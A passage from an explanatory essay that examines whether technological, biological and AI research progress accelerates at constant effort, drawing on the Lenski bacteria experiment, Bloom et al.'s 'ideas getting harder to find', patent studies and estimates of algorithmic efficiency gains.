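Here w is average fitness relative to the original bacteria, and t is the number of generations. Fitness rises by about 46% in the first 10,000 generations but by less than 2% between generations 50,000 and 60,000.

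We can read φ from this formula. With a fixed team, A^(1−φ) rises by the same amount every year. Here w^10.5 rises by the same amount every generation (10.5 is 1/0.095). So 1−φ is about 10.5 and φ is about −9.5, which means that doubling fitness would slow progress by a factor of more than 700. On this curve, the bacteria would need about 286,000 generations, or almost 120 years, to become twice as fit as their ancestors, and about 8,500 years to become three times as fit.

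Wiser and colleagues gave two reasons for the slowdown. First, the same beneficial mutation tends to help less in bacteria that are already fitter. Second, lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, and because the bacteria don't have sex, they can't combine those mutations in one descendant. This competition wastes some of the search effort.

The power law has no upper limit, and so far fitness hasn't reached one. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, an evolutionary biologist might once have expected the bacteria to reach their optimum within a few thousand generations. Lenski and colleagues tested the power law by running more than 1,100 competitions with samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Average fitness rose by 5.1% over those 20,000 generations. The power law had predicted 3.9%, while a rival curve that levels off had predicted 1.3%. The gain was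 slightly larger in the second 10,000 generations than in the first, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Three of the nine populations in this test had evolved higher mutation rates, so their search effort had increased. That makes the long-term slowdown more striking, because the extra effort should have made it smaller.

The size of the slowdown depends on how fitness is defined. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, found that the choice of definition can change whether one mutation's effect seems to depend on other mutations. Fitness in this experiment measures success against a rival. As *The stagnation paradox* explains, the evolved bacteria produce fewer cells than their ancestors when each grows alone, partly because their cells are larger. Still, if fitness is redefined as any power of this measure, the percentage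 gain per generation falls over time.

### The population that learned to eat citrate

The solution in the flasks contains citrate as well as sugar, but *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations began to grow on citrate. This second food source made the population several times larger.

Zachary Blount and others in Lenski's laboratory thawed samples of this population from different dates and let them evolve again. New citrate users appeared only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so earlier mutations must have made the change more likely. The decisive mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, placing a copy of the gene that lets the cell take in citrate next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. The first citrate users grew poorly on citrate, and further mutations then improved their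 growth.

This is a small cascade of the kind Yudkowsky described. Earlier mutations made the citrate mutation accessible, and the citrate mutation created new things to improve. Until the bacteria could use citrate, their conditions and daily routine were the same as in the other flasks. Afterwards, the larger population produced more mutants per day, so later progress no longer came from constant search effort. The other eleven populations had no such breakthrough, which suggests that these breakthroughs are rare in such a simple environment.

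The fitness curve largely excludes this event because Lenski and colleagues left the citrate population out of their later test. The standard competitions don't work for bacteria that can use a second food. They also left out two populations whose colonies they could no longer count reliably. So their results describe what happens when a population keeps improving at the same task, but provide little evidence about how much a new way of life can increase fitness.

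The experiment is strong evidence that accumulating beneficial mutations does not by itself make the next one easier to find. It is weaker evidence about life as a whole, because wild organisms live among other evolving species and encounter far more potential foods than a flask contains.

### The cost of complexity

A more complex organism might also be harder to improve. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher described the reason in 1930 with a model in which an organism has many traits, each with an ideal value, and a mutation shifts them in random directions. A mutation that slightly shifts only one trait has almost an even chance of bringing the organism closer to the ideal, but one that shifts hundreds of traits at once improves some and worsens others, and the overall result is usually worse.

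Suppose every trait is a distance δ from its ideal value, and a mutation shifts m of them by random amounts, typically of size s. The helpful and harmful shifts mostly cancel out, so their net effect grows only with the square root of m. But each shift also carries a small penalty for the risk of overshooting, and these penalties add up in proportion to m. The chance that the mutation is an improvement is roughly the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

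s·√m / (2δ)

If a mutation's size, s, is a fifth of the organism's distance from its ideal, δ, a mutation that affects 4 traits has about a 42% chance of being an improvement. With 100 traits the chance is 16%, with 400 it is 2.3%, and with 900 it is about 0.1%. The chance also falls as organisms approach their ideal, because δ gets smaller while mutations stay the same size. Fisher's model therefore predicts both a penalty for complexity and fishing out, in which past improvements make further ones harder to find.

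In 2000 the biologist H. Allen Orr calculated that this effect, which he called the "cost of complexity", makes the rate of adaptation fall at least in proportion to the number of traits. An organism with ten times as many traits would adapt at most a tenth as fast. *Evolution of biological cooperation* reports a similar barrier in a wide class of models that use yes-or-no traits. If complexity is part of the stock, a larger stock slows further adaptation, which is the opposite of Yudkowsky's feedback.

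The usual reply to Orr is that genes act in modules. Orr assumed that every mutation affects every trait, but the formula depends on m, the number of traits a mutation changes. If a gene affects only the teeth, the organism can acquire a better kidney without making the teeth harder to improve. Günter Wagner and colleagues found support for this in a 2008 study of mouse skeletons, in which most of the gene regions they identified affected only a small share of the 70 traits they measured.

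This reply greatly weakens Orr's argument, but modularity doesn't make evolution accelerate. If each mutation affects four traits, its chance of being an improvement is about 42% whether the organism has ten traits or a thousand. Modules keep that chance from falling as organisms become more complex, much as Hora's finished assemblies kept his later work from getting harder.

### Human brains

Yudkowsky had used the human lineage as his most vivid example of progress at constant effort, but by 2013 he thought selection on hominid brains had almost certainly become stronger, perhaps by a lot.

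He changed his view because the more our ancestors did with their brains, the more their survival and reproduction depended on intelligence rather than on traits such as strength. Total selection on a species has limits, but it can shift from one trait to another. The fossils show a fairly modest acceleration, and he judged that brain size had grown at a steady or moderately rising pace.

Suppose brains improved twice as fast in the last million years as in the million before. If selection stayed equally strong, each unit of selection achieved twice as much, which is acceleration at constant effort. If selection became three times as strong, each unit achieved a third less, which is fishing out. The fossils are compatible with either explanation. Yudkowsky accepted this in a footnote, writing that improvements may have become easier to find as brains became more sophisticated, but that we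 can't strongly conclude it. So the example no longer supports the claim he first used it to illustrate.

He still thought that improvements couldn't have become much harder to find. A mutation that gives its carrier a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 500,000 the spread takes about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance is only 0.6% and the spread takes about 8,750 generations. If the gains from each mutation had shrunk that much, he argued, brains would have almost stopped improving. This usefully limits how far the gains could have fallen, but those gains are in fitness rather than intelligence. He conceded that small gains in intelligence could have brought large gains in fitness, for instance if people strongly preferred mates who seemed even slightly smarter.

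He also argued that if each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the last, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. Many species are poisonous, for example, and none is far more poisonous than all the others. But this argument assumes that other species were under similar pressure to become smarter. If selection for intelligence was much stronger in our ancestors than in those of chimpanzees, a large gap could have opened even while improvements were getting harder.

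Selection may have changed even more recently. Yudkowsky cited a 2007 paper in which John Hawks and colleagues claimed that the rate of genetic change in humans may have risen a hundredfold since the start of farming. He noted that much of this change may have involved the ability to digest milk and wheat, or skin colour suited to different latitudes, rather than intelligence. Hawks and colleagues attributed the increase largely to population growth, because more people produce more mutations.

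## Did human technology speed up by more than the effort put into it?

Larger populations produce more inventions, just as they produce more genetic mutations, so technology could have sped up because there were more people. The world had perhaps five million inhabitants when farming began and has more than eight billion now. The twentieth century contained roughly 600 times as many years of human life as a century at the start of farming. If technology advanced a hundred times as far in the twentieth century, it still advanced only a sixth as far per year of human life.

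*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that ideas get harder to find while people get better at finding them. It concludes that the second effect has generally been stronger, because progress has accelerated over the long run. But it counts larger total inputs as part of getting better at finding ideas, so extra people could account for all of the acceleration, even if each of them found improvements more slowly than their ancestors did.

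In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of human history since one million BC in which population growth and technological progress speed each other up. He assumed that each person is about equally likely to have a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. A larger population therefore improves technology faster. For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer, so the population grew and produced still more ideas.

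To see what this does to estimates of φ, we can add the population, P, to the growth equation:

dA/dt = c · P^λ · A^φ

The exponent λ again allows for duplicated work. Suppose there is none, so λ is , and that the population is proportional to the stock of technology. The pace of progress is then proportional to A^(φ+1), so we can at best estimate φ + 1 from the record of technology. If φ is 0, the stock grows exponentially, although with a fixed population it would grow by the same amount each year. If φ is −0.5, yearly gains still rise, although with a fixed population they would shrink. Technology could therefore have accelerated for thousands of years even if ideas were getting harder to find.

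Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500 the Old World, which had the most land and people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. This supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, although the regions also differed in which plants and animals people could farm. It doesn't show whether technological progress would have sped up in a population of fixed size.

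### More researchers, the same growth

Modern research has better records of effort. In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a growth model in which φ is 1. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) explains that if a given amount of research produces 3% growth in this model, it can do so forever, and twice as much research would produce 6%.

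Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the amount of research had risen enormously while growth had stayed roughly constant. In his own model φ is below 1, and the percentage growth rate of technology settles at

g = λ · n / (1 − φ)

where n is the percentage by which the number of researchers grows each year. If that number grows by 4% a year, λ is 1 and φ is −1, technology improves by 2% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, percentage growth falls towards zero. So Jones's argument rules out exponential growth at constant effort, but yearly gains can still rise if φ is above 0. Romer said in a 2018 interview that Jones was right about the need for some kind of diminishing returns.

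Other economists tried to defend Romer's model by suggesting that a growing economy keeps adding products, so the number of researchers working on each product might not have risen. Checking this requires measuring progress and effort for individual products.

### Moore's law with a fixed staff

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares technological progress with research effort for several products. Its best-known result is that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

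The 2017 working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* compares growth in the number of transistors on a chip with growth in research effort. The number of transistors doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is continuous growth of 35% a year. To measure effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. They divided the total by the average income of men with a university degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold while the transistor growth rate stayed the same, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Other ways of counting the industry's spending give a rise in effort of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

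In 2008 Yudkowsky treated Moore's law as exponential progress by unchanged human brains, meaning that the brain's way of learning had stayed the same. That is true of chip engineers. But the 18-fold rise confirms Bostrom's remark that the effort behind Moore's law kept growing, so Moore's law is not an example of exponential progress at constant effort.

We can estimate what a fixed staff would have achieved. Bloom and colleagues use an exponent β, which equals 1 − φ. They divide the yearly fall in growth per researcher by the yearly growth of the stock, which gives 7/35, or 0.2, so φ is 0.8. If the staff of 1971 had never grown, the solution of the growth equation would be

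A^0.2 = 1 + 0.07·t

After 43 years, A^0.2 is about 4, so A is about 1,000, and a chip would have had about a thousand times as many transistors as in 1971 instead of roughly three million times. The first doubling would have taken about two years and the tenth more than seven. But the same staff would have been adding about 260 times as many transistors a year at the end as at the start.

Moore's law is therefore evidence against the exponential version of Yudkowsky's claim but is consistent with the weaker version, in which yearly gains rise at constant effort. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, φ is slightly higher. With λ at 0.75, φ is about 0.85, and the fixed staff would have achieved a nearly 3,000-fold increase.

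Part of this φ probably reflects better searchers. Chip engineers had faster computers every year, and a budget that could hire the same number of researchers bought far more computing power in 2014 than in 1971. The industry also benefited from discoveries in other fields, such as materials science. Without this help, growth per researcher would have fallen faster. Bloom and colleagues may also have missed some early research, which would overstate the rise in effort. They tried to avoid this by including older firms such as Fairchild, since Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

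### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

The table converts other estimates from the working paper into φ. Bloom and colleagues used two measures of research for each crop, so each crop has two results. For the economy as a whole, they used total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in growth per researcher | φ |
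|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.8 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | −2.4 |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | −6.2 or −3.5 |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | −5.3 or −2.8 |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | −1.5 or 1.9 |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | −5.8 or −2.7 |

Chips are much more favourable to Yudkowsky's claim than most of the other cases are. For the US economy, a φ of −2.4 means that if productivity doubled, the same researchers would add less than a fifth as much to it each year. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and percentage growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41.

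Duplicated work could explain some of this decline, but it would have to be extreme to explain all of it. On these figures, φ for the economy reaches 0 only if λ is about 0.16, which means doubling the number of researchers would increase their combined output by only 12%.

In medical research, by contrast, progress per unit of effort rose before it fell. Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by better cancer survival with the number of publications about clinical trials. The years saved per trial rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Ideas may therefore get easier to find while a field is young and harder to find later, as we would expect if new components at first open up more combinations than researchers use up. But these figures can't confirm that explanation, and the number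 of published trials is a crude measure of effort.

Even if ideas get harder to find within each field, overall progress could still speed up if researchers kept opening new fields, moving from steam power to electricity, then to semiconductors and gene editing. Bloom and colleagues included the whole economy in their study for this reason, and growth per researcher fell there too. They acknowledged that if all the extra researchers went into improving existing products, a constant number might still be inventing new ones as productively as ever. They considered this unlikely because there is no clear reason for that number to stay constant as the population grows.

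### What counts as an idea?

The strongest objections concern how Bloom and colleagues measured progress. They defined an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Guzey and colleagues recalculated the chip result assuming that an idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, while research effort had risen 18-fold, so by that measure the average researcher had become about 64,000 times more productive. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a similar point with slightly different figures, arguing that it should surprise no one that going from 32 million to 64 million times the 1970 density takes 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did.

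These objections are consistent with the estimate that φ is 0.8, which already implies that a fixed staff's yearly gains rise. Bloom and colleagues replied to Guzey and colleagues that ideas have no natural unit, and that the Bloom finding concerns exponential growth. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it makes their paper's title misleading. They had already suggested that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

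For crops, the choice between percentages and fixed amounts matters less. Guzey and colleagues point out that yields grew along a roughly straight line. If yearly gains stayed the same while the number of researchers rose, each researcher added fewer bushels as well as a smaller percentage. The same is true of US productivity, which has also grown along a straight line since 1950.

The case against using productivity to measure innovation is stronger. US total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, even though the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled, and it is implausible that Italian technology got worse over that period. Free services such as Wikipedia can also reduce measured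 output when they replace products that people used to buy. The φ of −2.4 for the economy could therefore be far too low.

Guzey and colleagues also tried to show that the 18-fold rise in effort on chips could be overstated. Leaving out research on things other than semiconductors reduces the rise to 8-fold, as in one of Bloom and colleagues' own measures. If half of the remaining research had nothing to do with chip density, the rise was 4-fold. If the best engineers had also left for software and the average researcher had a quarter as many ideas as before, effort didn't rise at all. If ageing firms also took twice as long to use new ideas, effort fell by half.

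The last two steps are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that effort stayed constant. But they are right that dividing by wages may not correct for talent. Steve Wozniak, who went on to design Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate. The dispute barely affects the weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim. If effort rose 4-fold, φ is about 0.9, and if it fell by half, φ is about 1.05. Whether a fixed staff could have kept up exponential growth depends on the adjustments, but its yearly gains would have risen in every case.

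### More patents, less growth

Patents measure new ideas more directly than productivity does. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They found that the average number of patents per unit of R&D rose, and that a given percentage increase in R&D brought at least as large an increase in patents as before. The link between a firm's patent growth and its growth in output per worker also stayed fairly steady, but the growth that patents didn't account for declined. The 2025 version of the paper also reports little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents.

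If patents measure ideas well, the number of successes at constant effort has risen. This is the best recent evidence against the view that researchers are running out of ideas. But firms can also file more patents because lawyers encourage it or because the rules change, and a patent on a small improvement counts as much as one on a large improvement. Fort and colleagues also relate percentage growth in patents to percentage growth in output, which implies that a firm would not get steady exponential growth from the same number of patents every year. Their result therefore weakens the claim that ideas are harder to find much more than it weakens the claim that exponential growth takes more and more research.

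Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) offer another explanation for weak growth in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a study of US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. They found that research had become more effective, but that rivals' research had too, so each firm's discoveries became obsolete sooner. Suppose a competitor used to replace a firm's design after ten years and now does so after five. The firm's engineers may find improvements as fast as ever while their work contributes less to the firm's productivity. An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

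### New combinations of old parts

Patents also give some idea of whether inventors are running out of things to combine. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, studied US patents from 1790 to 2010. The patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. For example, a patent might combine a code for superconductors with one for measuring instruments. There were about 161,000 codes.

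Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations of codes all grew exponentially. After that, new codes became much rarer, but new combinations kept pace with patents. Throughout the two centuries, about 60% of patents used a combination that no earlier patent had. In the nineteenth century, nearly half of patents had only one code, but that share later fell to about 12%.

Inventors were evidently able to keep inventing with few new types of component, because the existing ones can form far more combinations than anyone has tried. But the 60% is a share of patents, which record only successes. To know whether inventors' success rate rose, we would need a record of failed attempts, or at least of the hours they worked. The slowdown in new codes may also be partly due to how patents are classified. When the patent office creates a code, it also assigns that code to older patents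 that fit, so a technology can seem to have arrived long before anyone recognised it as a separate type.

A 2018 study by the economist Matt Clancy found evidence of both learning and fishing out in patents. When inventors show that two technologies work well together, others learn from their success and try the pair in new inventions. But each pair offers a limited number of good inventions, which inventors eventually use up. If both effects are real, a field needs new pairs to keep its hit rate from falling, as the baker needed new components.

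Elena Miu and colleagues (2018) studied how people improve one another's work in online programming contests, where everyone could see and copy the code and score of every entry. Most entrants made small changes to a leading program. A few tried something very different, which usually failed but occasionally brought a large improvement. The best programs became much better than any one entrant's first attempt, so sharing code clearly helped. However, each contest set a single problem and the number of entries varied, so they are no better than the long experiment with bacteria at showing whether accumulated knowledge makes further problems easier.

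### When knowledge outlives its discoverers

Human progress may have taken off because people began to keep more of what they learned. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues for this explanation over a sudden jump in learning ability in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Humans use culture to pass on some of what they learn, so each generation can start from what earlier generations knew.

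Pope estimates that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution makes one update per generation. Even if just one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution. The figure is very rough, since it assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection. But the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require anyone to become better at learning.

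This kind of takeoff differs from Yudkowsky's feedback. Suppose each generation discovers 100 skills and passes on half of everything it knows. The first generation passes on 50 skills, the second 75 and the third about 88, and the number levels off at 100. If people pass on 90% instead, it levels off at 900, and if they pass on 99%, at 9,900. Better transmission brings a burst of progress and then a plateau, because each generation forgets more as the stock of skills grows. Progress keeps accelerating only if each generation discovers more skills than the last.

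In 2008, Magnus Enquist and colleagues asked why human culture grows exponentially and reached a conclusion very close to Yudkowsky's. In their models, passing on culture isn't enough to produce exponential growth. Existing culture must also make people more creative, so that a larger stock leads to more new ideas. But the historical trends they wanted to explain, such as the numbers of musical works and scientific discoveries, come from populations that were also growing. More composers and scientists could have produced those trends even if culture had made none of them more creative.

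### The burden of knowledge

A larger stock of knowledge also takes longer to learn. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge and argued that people have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. He found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and that research teams were growing.

If a researcher studies until 25 and retires at 65, she has 40 years for research. Another five years of study would cut this to 35, so the same number of researchers would spend an eighth less time searching. She could instead specialise in a narrower subject, but then she needs colleagues who know the rest, and one project takes up the time of several people. The total effort spent on learning and research may stay constant while the share spent on new attempts shrinks.

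The burden of learning doesn't have to grow as fast as the stock of knowledge, because people can use much of what others know without learning it. A student can learn calculus from a textbook without reading Newton, and an engineer can put a chip in a machine without knowing how to make one. General insights can also replace many special tricks. If patents are a fair measure, the rise in patents per unit of R&D suggests that the burden hasn't overwhelmed researchers.

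In a 2011 article, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related argument about a "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to progress further, and the more complicated their theories become. In the growth equation, understanding one part of the brain would lower φ by revealing how much harder the rest is.

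Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had long predicted accelerating progress, replied that the brain can't be as complicated as his critics feared. The genome holds far too little information to specify every connection separately, so the brain must repeat patterns many times. This is a good argument that the brain's basic design has a short description, but a weaker argument that scientists will find that description quickly, since even a short computer program can be very hard to understand from its behaviour. Kurzweil's theory of accelerating returns doesn't hold effort constant either, because he expects people to invest more in a technology as it becomes more useful.

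*The Curve of Capability* is even more pessimistic about constant effort than Allen. It claims that each noticeable improvement in capability generally requires doubling the inputs. A programmer can do much more in two years than in one, but hardly any more in 366 days than in 365. On this view, science has kept advancing because the number of trained people and the power of their tools have grown exponentially. A fixed team would have to double its total working time for each further improvement, as the baker does when she tries random recipes.

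One reader objected that better algorithms can do far more than extra computing power. His example was RSA-129, a 129-digit number published in 1977 as a challenge to find its two prime factors. Even with computers improving at the rate of Moore's law, this was expected to take at least hundreds of years. Volunteers did it in 1994, largely because mathematicians had found much faster factoring methods, but also because the volunteers used the spare time of more than a thousand computers.

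## Does AI research get easier as its results accumulate?

The volunteers who factored RSA-129 had better methods and more computers than anyone had expected in 1977, and AI researchers have likewise been getting better methods and more computers every year. The knowledge AI researchers can build on includes published methods, open code, trained models, datasets, and test suites that show whether a change has helped. A researcher with a new idea for training a language model can download most of the software, text and tests she needs and change one part, instead of creating everything herself.

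Search effort in AI research consists of researchers' work and a great deal of computing power, because researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments. Trained models are hard to classify, because a model is part of the stock of knowledge when a researcher builds on it but part of the search effort when it writes her code.

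Constant effort would mean the same researchers, with the same skill, using the same chips. No leading AI company has worked that way for long. These companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Economists therefore have to estimate what a fixed team would achieve using data from years when effort was growing rapidly.

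### A faster rise in test scores

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch calculated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This is acceleration on the index's own scale, but it doesn't show that improvements became easier to find, because computing power and spending rose too.

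We can roughly estimate how much computing power contributed to the index's rise. According to Cunningham and colleagues, each doubling of the computing power used to train a model is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points. The computing power used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010, which would add 9 to 10.5 points a year. One common estimate is that better algorithms also triple what a unit of computing power achieves each year, which would add another 7 points. The total of 16 to 18 points is slightly more than the index has gained per year since 2024.

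So the recent pace is about what we would expect from steady growth in both. But the calculation gives the same pace for the years before 2024, when the index rose only about half as fast, so it doesn't explain the speedup. There is little public data on how much computing power companies have used to train models since 2024, so it's hard to say whether they searched harder or found improvements more easily.

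### Measuring better algorithms

Researchers separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger computers by comparing how much computing power methods from different years need to reach the same performance. Forethought lists several such measurements. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, Epoch estimated a doubling every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is almost a threefold gain per year, with a range from less than twofold to about fivefold.

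This efficiency can serve as A in the growth equation. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord notes that recent models of AI research, including one by Tom Davidson and colleagues, use efficiency because this avoids having to measure intelligence. Efficiency is also a practical unit, since computing power costs money. But it doesn't capture new abilities. OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying an existing model to hold a helpful conversation, and it is unclear how many doublings of efficiency that change was equivalent to.

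Recent estimates of efficiency gains in language models vary widely, and Cunningham and colleagues report three. In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated that efficiency triples each year in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and others put the gain at 3.5-fold a year for the whole process of making a model, and in 2026 Ho put it at 10-fold. Over five years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to a factor of 243, and a tenfold gain to 100,000.

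One reason for the spread is that researchers often calculate algorithmic progress as a remainder, the way economists calculate total factor productivity. They take the total improvement in capability, subtract what extra computing power would explain, and credit the rest to algorithms. Anything else that improved ends up in the remainder. Beren Millidge, for example, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better data can come from added knowledge, as when researchers learn to filter text better, or from more effort, as when a company pays more people to write training examples.

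### Gains that depend on size

Some new algorithms help large models much more than small ones. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* explains that most earlier estimates came from analysing published papers, but in 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to measure the effect of algorithms discovered between 2012 and 2023. The efficiency gains grew with the amount of computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team estimated that pretraining efficiency had improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest.

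This matters for constant effort because a team with a fixed set of computers can't keep training larger models. It would get less out of the same discoveries than the companies that made them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme model:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 leaves C at 10,000, because the computers are too small for the better algorithms to help. If T also grows to 1,000, C rises to a million. Someone who saw A and T grow together might wrongly conclude that algorithms alone could have produced much of that gain.

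Forethought raises a related worry. Whenever computers got bigger, researchers could look for algorithms that work at model sizes nobody had tried, which may have given them a new set of easy improvements. With fixed hardware, they would have to keep searching at the same model sizes, and improvements could become harder to find much faster than the historical record suggests.

### From r to φ

Most estimates for software are of a ratio called r rather than of φ itself. It is the factor that multiplies the growth of research effort in Jones's formula for long-run growth:

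r = λ / (1 − φ)

If r is 1.2 and research effort grows by 10% a year, technology grows by 12% a year. This ratio is popular because dividing technology's growth rate by that of research effort gives a rough estimate of it. Forecasters also care whether it exceeds 1, because of what that implies for AI systems that do research themselves.

But we can't work out what a fixed team would achieve from r alone. Rearranging the formula gives φ = 1 − λ/r, so we also need to know λ, the exponent that allows for duplicated work. With a fixed team, the stock grows in the long run as time to the power r/λ. Suppose r is 1.2. If λ is 0.6, φ is 0.5 and the stock grows as the square of time, so working ten times as long multiplies it by 100. If λ is 1, φ is about 0.17 and the stock grows as time to the power 1.2, so working ten times as long multiplies it by about 16.

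When research effort is growing, it is hard to tell how much progress came from extra researchers and how much from accumulated knowledge. If researchers duplicate a lot of work, the extra researchers can't have contributed much to past growth, so accumulated knowledge must have contributed more.

We can still draw two conclusions from r alone. If λ is at most 1, any r above 1 means φ is positive, so a fixed team's yearly gains rise. As long as r is finite and positive, φ is below 1, so the fixed team's percentage growth rate falls. Exponential growth at constant effort would require r to be infinite.

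Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They call this calibration very rough. The table shows the values of φ implied by the other estimates of algorithmic progress, still assuming that effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | φ if λ = 1 | φ if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | −1.71 | −0.35 |
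| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.83 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The estimates disagree about whether a fixed team would speed up or slow down, and in the 2.5-fold and 3-fold rows the answer also depends on λ. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses r = 1.25 and λ = 0.4. These values give 1−φ = 0.32 and φ = 0.68, so a fixed team's stock would grow roughly as the cube of time. The model allows for about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in 1−φ. If that means a factor of three in each direction, φ could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9.

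The symbol r also has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the exponent on A itself, so in his essay r = 1/2 means that A grows as the square of time. Economists use it for a ratio. If that ratio is 1/2 and λ is 1, then φ is −1, and a fixed team's stock grows only as the square root of time. The two are easy to confuse because when AI systems do all the research, Ord's r becomes λ + φ, which reaches 1 at exactly the same point as the economists' ratio.

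### Estimates by field

In 2020 Tamay Besiroglu studied whether better machine-learning models were getting harder to find, much as Bloom and colleagues had done for chips and crops. He later co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which estimates r for five kinds of software. These include computer vision, which here means recognising images, and reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error and is measured by how few trials a program needs. They also include SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under given limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

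| Field | Period | r (90% interval) | φ if λ = 1 | φ if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | 0.8 (0.6–1.1) | −0.21 | 0.39 |

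The central estimate of r is above 1 in four of the five fields. These results are more favourable to Yudkowsky's claim than most of the estimates for crops or the US economy, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. In computer vision, with λ at 1, the interval for φ runs from about −0.2 to 0.6.

Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement for each field except chess. They still estimated λ and φ separately, by starting with assumptions about likely values and adjusting them to fit the data. Their estimate of φ was almost exactly 0 for both computer vision and reinforcement learning, but the starting assumptions had already centred φ on 0, and the data barely changed that. The assumptions also kept φ below 1, so the method could not have found exponential growth at constant effort.

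More years of data don't necessarily help distinguish λ from φ. If the stock of knowledge and research effort both grow exponentially, every pair of λ and φ with the same ratio fits equally well. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for telling the two apart, 67 years of US productivity data provide only about as much information as three independent years.

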